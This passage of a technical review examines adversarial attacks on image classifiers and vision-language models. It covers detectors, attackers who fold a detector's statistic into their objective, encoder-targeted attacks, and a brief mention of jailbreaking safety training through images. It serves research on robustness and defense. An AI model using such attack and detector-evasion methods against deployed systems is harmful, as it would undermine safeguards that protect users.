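None of the 12 collections contains attacked images, and the correction may work less well on such images. A perturbation makes an image both less likely and harder to compress, so subtracting the compressed size would remove part of the signal that PixelDefend uses.

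In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain the misleading likelihoods differently. The most probable single outcome can be unlike nearly all the outcomes that occur. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is too improbable for anyone ever to see. They therefore test whether an image's likelihood is typical rather than high, so a suspiciously high likelihood also counts as unusual. Serrà and colleagues point out that this test needs a batch of similar images, so it can't be used on a single failure. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model, also have the complexity bias.

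### Splitting an image into natural and perturbed parts

If an investigator who lacks the original image could remove the perturbation, the label of the cleaned image could substitute for the label of the original. Song and colleagues built a tool that attempts this by replacing each value in the image in turn with the one to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, within 16 brightness levels of the old value. Against the standard iterative attack with a budget of 8 levels, the tool raised a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 46%. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%, which means it changed the label of at least 7% of them, so a changed label does not prove that an image was attacked.

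*F2AT* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) splits images by bit-plane. Each plane holds one bit of every 8-bit pixel value, from the bit worth 128 down to the bit worth 1. The method assigns the top two planes to the "natural pattern" and the lower six to the "perturbed pattern", because small changes mostly affect the low planes.

The split is only approximate. A pixel value of 130 has an upper part of 128 and a lower part of 2. If an attack lowers the value by 8, to 122, the upper part becomes 64 and the lower part 58, so a small perturbation has halved the supposedly natural part. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8 levels alters the upper part about 9% of the time. The lower planes of a clean image also contain its fine texture, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these planes hold details that help accuracy and that a strict separation is difficult.

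They use the split to train networks, not to detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 46.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 42.9% after ordinary adversarial training. The split can evidently help training even if it isn't accurate enough to explain an individual error.

An image can also be divided by frequency. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the fine detail (the higher frequencies) from clean and attacked images, then restored it gradually. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on both kinds of image when only coarse content was present. As finer detail returned, accuracy on the clean images kept rising, while accuracy on the attacked images peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. Most of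 the attack's effect on these networks therefore came from the middle and high frequencies.

On transformers, the attack already had an effect at low and middle frequencies, where the gap between clean and attacked images was 10 to 20 points, so no single cut-off can separate the perturbation from the image for every model. Even on convolutional networks, the best filter setting restored the correct label for only 40% of attacked images. Chen, Yang and colleagues also swapped frequency bands between each attacked image and its original, which locates the attack's effect more directly but requires the original.

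### Attacks and natural errors as separate classes

To show why a prediction failed, a detector has to distinguish attacks from natural errors, but most detectors are designed for other purposes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) notes that some researchers test whether a monitor finds the model's errors, while others test whether it finds threats such as attacks or unfamiliar conditions. An error monitor should flag a misclassified image whether or not it was attacked, while a threat monitor should flag an attacked image even if the model labels it correctly.

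Some detectors sort images into more than two classes. The detector in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (2021) has one natural class and 11 attack classes. It reached 93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 96% on attacked ones. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) adds a class for unintentional noise, which addresses the confusion that affects PixelDefend's score. But the classes in both papers describe what happened to the image, so an unmodified photograph that the model gets wrong still belongs to the natural or original class, and that label doesn't explain why the prediction failed.

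Evidence on natural errors is mixed. *AdvCheck* (2023) measures how sensitive a network is to small changes around an image. On CIFAR-10, 500 misclassified training images and 500 images with simulated weather effects had sensitivity similar to that of attacked images. The detector flagged them too, so it can help catch errors but cannot identify their cause.

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) reports a measure that separates attacks from natural errors. The measure is how much the network's output probabilities change when the image is flipped left to right. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Carlini–Wagner attacks produced much larger changes than natural errors, while the changes for natural errors overlapped with those for correct predictions. A large change after flipping would point to an attack rather than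 a hard image.

Other attacks may not behave this way. Crawford and colleagues attacked images with ordinary projected gradient descent, and the images nearly always kept the attacker's label after random flips and crops. This doesn't strictly contradict the result from Bahat and colleagues, who measure changes in all the probabilities and not just the top label. But it does show that a prediction can stay the same under flips and crops and still be the result of an attack.

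### Attackers who know the detector

All of these statistics could mislead an investigator if the attacker planned for them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods and concluded that the properties these methods relied on are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. The attacker simply adds the detector to the objective. In the test described in *USAD* (2026), the attacker maximises

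classification loss − detection statistic

within the perturbation budget, so the search favours perturbations that fool the classifier and look normal to the detector. For an entropy detector, the attacker can require the entropy to stay in its usual range. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) uses attacks of this kind to test an entropy-based defence for programs that recognise AI-generated pictures.

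Failed attempts to bypass a detector are weak evidence that it is secure. Song and colleagues tried to attack their purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged. Bahat and colleagues claim only that targeted attackers who know about their flip test need a visible perturbation to pass it.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a more general reason for caution by showing that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier. The paper counts a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance ε. Given an input perturbed by up to ε/2, the new classifier would search all images within ε/2 of that input for one the detector accepts, then use the detector's label for it.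 The search always succeeds because the clean original is in range, and the label is correct because every image in range is within ε of the original. The search would be far too slow in practice, but a claim of near-perfect detection at 8/255 implies near-perfect robust classification at 4/255.

Recent detectors use vision-language models, and their papers usually report such tests. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on projected gradient descent attacks also performed well on four others, and tests it against attackers who know the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) also tests attacks on the classifier and detector together. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) needs no attacked images for calibration. It measures how closely clean images match ten phrases,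 including "An image with unnatural texture" and "An image with noise", and flags images outside the normal range. Because of the noise phrase, it could well flag grainy photographs that were not attacked.

### How often an alarm is right

If attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when nobody tries to evade it. If 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 attacked images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. With Amirian and colleagues' best result, 95.4% detection at 1% false alarms, about 49% of alarms would be correct.

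Complexity can make this worse for some images. Suppose the 5% average false-alarm rate combines a rate of 41% on the busiest tenth of clean images with 1% on the rest, and attacks are equally common in both groups. An alarm is then correct 49% of the time for an ordinary image but only about 2% of the time for a busy one.

The investigator also knows that the model got the image wrong, which changes the calculation. Suppose the model misclassifies 10% of clean images and 90 of the 100 attacked ones. That gives 990 natural errors and 90 errors on attacked images, of which the detector flags about 86. Whether an alarm means anything now depends on how often the detector flags natural errors:

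| False-alarm rate on natural errors | Natural errors flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 63% |
| 20% | 198 | 30% |
| 95% | about 941 | 8% |

In the last row, the detector flags natural errors as often as attacks, so an alarm adds no information, and the probability that the error was on an attacked image stays at 8%. A detector's false-alarm rate on all clean images, rather than only the misclassified ones, can't show which row applies.

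Correctly detecting an attack on an image does not establish that the attack caused the misclassification. If the attacker chose images at random, the model would have misclassified about 10 of the 100 without any perturbation.

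## What decides the outcome in vision-language models

In a vision-language model that answers in writing, three components process the image before the model answers, so an attack can distort the model's internal representation of a scene without changing the answer. Researchers disagree about which component decides the outcome, partly because they define a successful attack differently.

### From image to text

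The image encoder, usually a transformer, turns each patch of the image into a visual token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings. A projector converts the visual tokens into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, also called the decoder, then writes the answer. In the notation of Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, slightly simplified, the answer z to a question q about an image x is

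z = F(M(I(x)), q)

where I is the encoder, M the projector and F the decoder. The projector can be a single linear layer, as in the model LLaVA, or a small network that picks out the visual features most relevant to the question, as in BLIP-2.

The decoder writes one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. To attack such a model, researchers often choose a target sentence y and lower its loss:

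L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

This calculation supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step (teacher forcing), but a model answering freely has to continue from its own words. If the target is "A dog", the model might give "dog" a high probability after "A" but begin its own answer with "The" and never produce the target.

### What counts as success

Researchers count an attack as successful if it changes the caption, produces a chosen phrase or corrupts the visual tokens. Success at even the first of these depends on the question the model is asked. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared their encoder attack, VT-Attack, with an earlier attack computed through the whole model. The table gives the share of wrong answers from the model Otter. They judged the answers by hand, using ten prompts for each type of question.

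| Change to the image | Brief caption | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Attack through the whole model | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack, encoder only | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

The attack through the whole model ruined most brief captions, with a success rate of 81%, but hardly affected the other answers, including detailed descriptions. Much of the visual information must therefore have survived. Testing only brief captions would overstate how well the attack works on other questions.

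The noise row also includes natural errors, which probably make up most of it. Otter's average CLIP score, which measures how well a caption fits the image, was 30.87 without noise and 30.84 with it. Wang, Cao and colleagues used noise closer to the attack's size. They added Gaussian noise of magnitude 8/255 to clean images, and BLIP-2's score fell from 30.44 to 30.29. VT-Attack lowered it to 20.32 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so the adversarial pattern accounts for nearly all of the drop.

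### Failures without a perturbation

Vision-language models also fail on unperturbed images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on classification, question answering and segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to an object). The hard images were photographs with misleading text, the ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and generated pictures of animals.

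Only ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs of ordinary scenes. The generated pictures came from prompts, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", that a genetic algorithm evolved to cause as many errors as possible. CLIP's accuracy of 38.25% on these pictures, with ten classes to choose from, is therefore not an estimate of how often it fails in everyday use.

Versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP. This is better evidence against a single cause for natural and adversarial errors than the earlier comparison between ResNet-50s, because CLIP was not used to select ImageNet-A's photographs. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best in nearly every test.

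In cluttered ImageNet-A scenes, heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the output were spread out for CLIP and BLIP-2 but stayed on the main object for SigLIP2. This suggests that clutter makes some models rely less on the main object, but the heatmaps are only examples, and Jia and colleagues did not measure or vary clutter. They traced some of CLIP's errors on misleading text to particular attention heads (small units inside the encoder) that respond strongly to writing. They found no such pattern for ImageNet-A and acknowledge that failures on these photographs are hard to attribute to any one component. Their tests mostly used frozen encoders with task-specific additions, so they show little about the decoder.

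### Scene complexity and attacks on the encoder

VT-Attack gives some direct evidence on complexity because it combines three objectives that Wang, Cao and colleagues also tested separately:

- The feature objective pushes each visual token away from its original value.
- The relation objective groups similar tokens into clusters, which often correspond to objects or regions, and pushes each token away from the centre of its original cluster.
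- The semantic objective makes the encoder's summary of the whole image match its caption less well.

They measured each image's complexity by counting the segments that the Segment Anything model found in it. On LLaVA, the feature and relation objectives succeeded less often as the number of segments rose, while the semantic objective's success rate was not sensitive to it. They explain that a complex image puts more intricate information into the visual tokens, which makes the tokens harder to disrupt, but that even a complex image can have a short, simple description.

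The scoring might also produce this decline. An attack counted as successful when the caption did not match the facts, and LLaVA's captions under the combined attack were often generic, such as "a person holding a cup". In a busy street scene, such a caption may happen to be true. The success rate would then fall with complexity even if the attack destroyed as much information in complex images as in simple ones. This would not explain why the semantic objective behaved differently. If LLaVA makes more natural errors on complex images, those errors would instead raise the success rate on them.

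The result is also hard to compare with those for classifiers. Images with many segments usually have smaller objects, and small objects made images easier to attack in the classifier tests. But a caption can be correct without mentioning any particular object, whereas a classifier has to identify the one the benchmark labels.

### The same image pairs on four models

Testing several models on the same images holds complexity fixed, so any difference must come from the models or from how well the attack suits them. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested several models on 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet images. For each pair, they perturbed the source image to bring its encoder output closer to that of the target image. Another language model then judged whether the tested model's description of the perturbed image matched the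 target. In the untargeted version, it judged whether that description differed from the description of the original image.

The L-infinity budgets were large: 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13, 26 and 51 brightness levels.

| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
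| FastVLM | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. The differences between models are far too large to be chance, since the rates varied by only a few points over four runs. But several details suggest that the attack may just have been poorly suited to this model.

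Every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so a well-fitted attack should do at least as well with the larger budget. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the attack did no better at 0.20, which suggests that the search was failing to use the larger budget. The search always stopped after 50 steps. The published algorithm moves the pixels by a multiple of the raw gradient, so if the code does the same, the step size depends on the scale of each encoder's gradients. The researchers also had to adapt the attack to each model because some expose intermediate layers and others only the final output.

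The 2% may not be above chance. Roughly 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so about 1.4% of random image pairs would show two dogs, and a lenient judge could accept a description of one dog as matching the other. Running the judge on unattacked source images would measure the baseline directly.

Phi-3.5-Vision's description changed 93% of the time in the untargeted test, so the model isn't robust in general, although without a noise control it is uncertain how many of these changes required an adversarial pattern. It would help to report how close the encoder's output for each attacked image came to the target. If the output reached the target and the description still did not match, a later component must be responsible for the resistance. If the output barely moved, either the encoder is robust or the attack was weak, and a stronger attack could distinguish between the two.

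*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attacks changed three models' captions for 100 images, with L-infinity budgets of 0.002 to 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.3 brightness levels. Captions from Qwen2.5-VL (7B) changed most and those from Gemma 3 changed least. The paper links this difference to the models' linear layers. These layers shrink some directions of their input almost to zero, and an attack can move the representation into those directions, where information is lost.

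Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest proportion of layers with such directions, but their own figures are 27.7% for LLaVA-1.5, 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.2% for Gemma 3. With only three models, any ranking could match by luck. They also tuned their new attack to each model, and for Qwen2.5-VL the tuning removed one of the attack's two objectives. On Qwen2.5-VL, pushing the representation towards the strongly shrunk directions changed captions much more than pushing it towards the amplified ones, which supports the mechanism better than the ranking does.

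### An attack that the caption does not show

In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that an attack corrupts the encoder's output for every image, and the decoder determines whether the corruption reaches the text. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL (7B) on 200 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, with the target caption "A coconut." and an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

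The attack had two stages of 500 steps each. The first used only the encoder and tried to pull its output towards the target concept. The second refined the perturbation through the whole model with teacher forcing. The researchers then sorted the images into three groups:

| Group | Images | Loss after the encoder stage | Target word in the free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | Below 0.5 | Yes |
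| Gap | 9 | Below 0.5 | No |
| Resistant | 153 | 0.5 or above | Not part of the definition |

The encoder stage reached its threshold on 47 images, and the target word appeared in the text for 38 of them (81%). On these figures, success at the encoder usually led to success in the text. The nine "gap" images, where the encoder stage succeeded but the word never appeared, are the exceptions and the clearest examples of the effect in the title.

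### Texture and encoder loss

Arokiaraj and colleagues tested whether simple image statistics predict the loss after the encoder stage. A lower loss means the encoder was easier to corrupt, so a negative correlation between a statistic and the loss means that images with higher values of that statistic were easier to attack.

| Image statistic | Correlation with encoder loss |
|---|---|
| Object Texture Intensity | −0.050 |
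| Structural regularity | −0.033 |
| Whole-image texture intensity | −0.275 |
| High-frequency energy | −0.299 |

Whole-image texture and high-frequency energy weakly predict loss. Each explains only about 8% or 9% of its variation, but both correlations are statistically significant (p = 0.0001 and p < 0.001). They are also clearly stronger than the −0.050 correlation for Object Texture Intensity, which the abstract presents as the best predictor before concluding that pixel statistics have essentially no predictive power. With 200 images, the Object Texture Intensity result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.19 and 0.09.

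Images with more texture tended to be easier to corrupt. This agrees with Pestana and colleagues, who found more texture in the images that were easy to attack, but not with *OTI*, which reports that images with weak texture were easier to attack in classifiers. However, the classifier experiments count wrong labels, whereas this one measures how far an encoder moved towards one chosen concept.

Background clutter could explain why whole-image texture predicted the loss better than object texture. An earlier object measure used a rectangular box around the object instead of its outline and gave a correlation of −0.218. A box includes some background, so the correlation strengthened as the measured area included more of the scene. However, this version also averaged texture per pixel, which removes the effect of object size, so the background may not be the only reason for the difference.

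Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest instead that texture measures developed for convolutional networks do not suit a transformer encoder. This explanation is doubtful for Object Texture Intensity, because the *OTI* experiments included transformers as both surrogates and targets.

They also trained classifiers on the image statistics and report 69.0% accuracy, which fell to 64.0% when they added 72 co-occurrence features and used a random forest. They don't say which labels the classifiers had to predict. If the task was to separate the resistant images from the rest, calling every image resistant would be right 76.5% of the time, which is better than both classifiers. If they split the images at the median loss, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 69.0% would be a modest improvement.

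Object category seemed to matter more. Between 50% and 67% of images of trucks and trains were susceptible, but no images of birds or beds were. COCO has 80 categories, so 200 images allow only 2.5 per category on average, and 67% could mean two images out of three. The researchers suggest that cluttered scenes are easier to attack because no single caption fits them well. VT-Attack's results for LLaVA suggest the opposite, but that experiment measured clutter by the number of segments and counted any wrong caption as a success. Neither experiment varied clutter while keeping the objects the same.

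*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of attacks on safety training, also found image statistics to be of limited use. Entropy and file size did not reliably distinguish the attack tiles in composite images from benign ones. The study did not resolve the role of compositional complexity.

### A rank that never changed

To find out where the attack fails, Arokiaraj and colleagues gave the model the first token, "A", and recorded where "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 tokens that could come next. It ranked 3,488th for all 200 images, with and without the attack. They call this an architectural constant, meaning that no perturbation within the budget can influence the language model at this point.

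A simpler explanation is that this measurement did not depend on the image. A working vision-language model should produce at least slightly different next-token probabilities for a photograph of a bed and one of a fruit stall, and slight differences are enough to reorder thousands of unlikely words. An identical rank for 200 different photographs would therefore be extremely unlikely if the measurement depended on the image, but it could easily arise if the software left out the image at this step or read the probabilities from the wrong position.

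The fixed rank also conflicts with the puzzle that motivated the experiment. The researchers say the attack drives the teacher-forced loss for the whole caption to near zero. If "coconut" ranks 3,488th, at least 3,487 other tokens are no less probable, so its probability is at most 1/3,488 and it contributes at least ln(3,488), or about 8.2, to the loss. The average loss over the caption's three tokens therefore cannot fall below about 2.7, however well the model predicts the other two. At least one of the two measurements must be wrong or describe something else.

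Repeating the measurement with a blank image would be a quick test. If the rank is still 3,488, the image was probably not reaching the calculation.

### Whether the decoder suppresses the attack

The evidence for the decoder's role comes from another measurement, the logit lens. It applies the model's final step to its internal state at an earlier layer and ranks the vocabulary as if the model had to choose a word at that point. The table shows how far the attack moved the rank of "coconut". Negative numbers mean the word moved towards the top.

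| Group | Shift at the projector | Shift at the decoder's last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38 images) | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Gap (9) | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Resistant (random 50 of 153) | −3,619 | +1,580 |

According to Arokiaraj and colleagues, the encoder corrupts all the images by a similar amount, and the decoder then amplifies the corruption in susceptible images and suppresses it in resistant ones. The reversal for resistant images starts around layers 15 to 18 of 28. At the last layer, a random susceptible image shifts further towards the target than a random resistant one about 79% of the time.

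But the susceptible and resistant groups differ in encoder loss by definition, because the encoder stage reached its threshold on all of the susceptible images and none of the resistant ones. A difference in the encoder could therefore cause a later difference in the decoder, for example through a change in the visual tokens that the rank of one word doesn't capture.

It is fairer to compare the susceptible images with the gap images, since the encoder stage reached its threshold on both. On the gap images, "coconut" moved up the ranking by an average of 3,232 places, almost as much as on the susceptible images. It should have moved down if the decoder had blocked the attack. The average is uncertain with only nine gap images, but it provides no evidence that the decoder suppressed "coconut".

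The rank shifts do not show amplification in the susceptible images either, because their shift shrank from 5,724 places at the projector to 3,754 at the last layer. The shift grew only in the gap images. The corruption at the projector is also not very even, since the shift there is 58% larger for susceptible images than for resistant ones.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the projector's output to separate susceptible from resistant images. It reached an AUROC of 0.858 on attacked images, so much of the difference between the groups exists before the decoder runs. They warn that this figure is partly circular because the encoder loss that defines the groups comes from the same representation. On the same images before the attack, the AUROC was 0.630, which weakly suggests that something in the original image makes the encoder easier or harder to corrupt, even if texture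 statistics mostly don't capture it.

Two details of the measurement also raise questions. The average rank of "coconut" at the last layer was 15,224 in the susceptible images, even though the model's answers for those images included the word. The logit lens was probably not reading the step at which the model generated it. The paper also mentions 56 visual token positions, but an image of this size produces 256 visual tokens after merging.

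Arokiaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one target caption. They could not run activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. This test would directly check whether layers 15 to 18 block the attack.

### Evidence for the encoder

Changing the encoder can make a vision-language model more robust, which suggests that the decoder doesn't decide most outcomes. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around encoders that had undergone adversarial training on very large sets of images and captions. Compared with versions using earlier robust encoders, which had to stay close to the original CLIP, these gained an average of 11.7% in question-answering accuracy under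 strong attacks. They also gained 28 points in CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

However, Malik and colleagues also retrained the projector and the language model, so the encoder was not the only difference between these models. A second experiment helps separate the components' effects. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, both with and without an attack, but brought a further improvement when the encoder was robust. The language model apparently could not learn to compensate for fragile visual tokens.

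They also found that randomly changing the image before it enters the model restored much of an ordinary model's performance, and they infer that the vulnerability passes mainly through the encoder. That inference is weaker because altering the image can disrupt a perturbation wherever in the model its effect arises, and because the attacker in this test did not know about the random changes.

VT-Attack comes closer to holding the encoder fixed while varying the decoder. Four of the models that Wang, Cao and colleagues tested share the same CLIP encoder but have different projectors, and together they use three different language models. Perturbations computed on the encoder alone lowered the average CLIP score on all four, from 30.9–32.0 to 16.8–20.3. None of the language models recovered the lost content, but their captions for the same attacked image were unrelated to one another, so the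 decoder seems to influence which wrong answer appears.

That difference may explain why Qwen2.5-VL looks resistant in one experiment and fragile in another. The attack targeting "coconut" produced that word on 19% of images, or slightly more if some of the resistant images also produced it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues substantially changed the same model's captions with a budget at most one-twelfth as large, and at a budget of 0.003 one description of a coastal scene became meaningless. Making a decoder write a particular unlikely word is much harder than depriving it of the information it needs to describe the scene.
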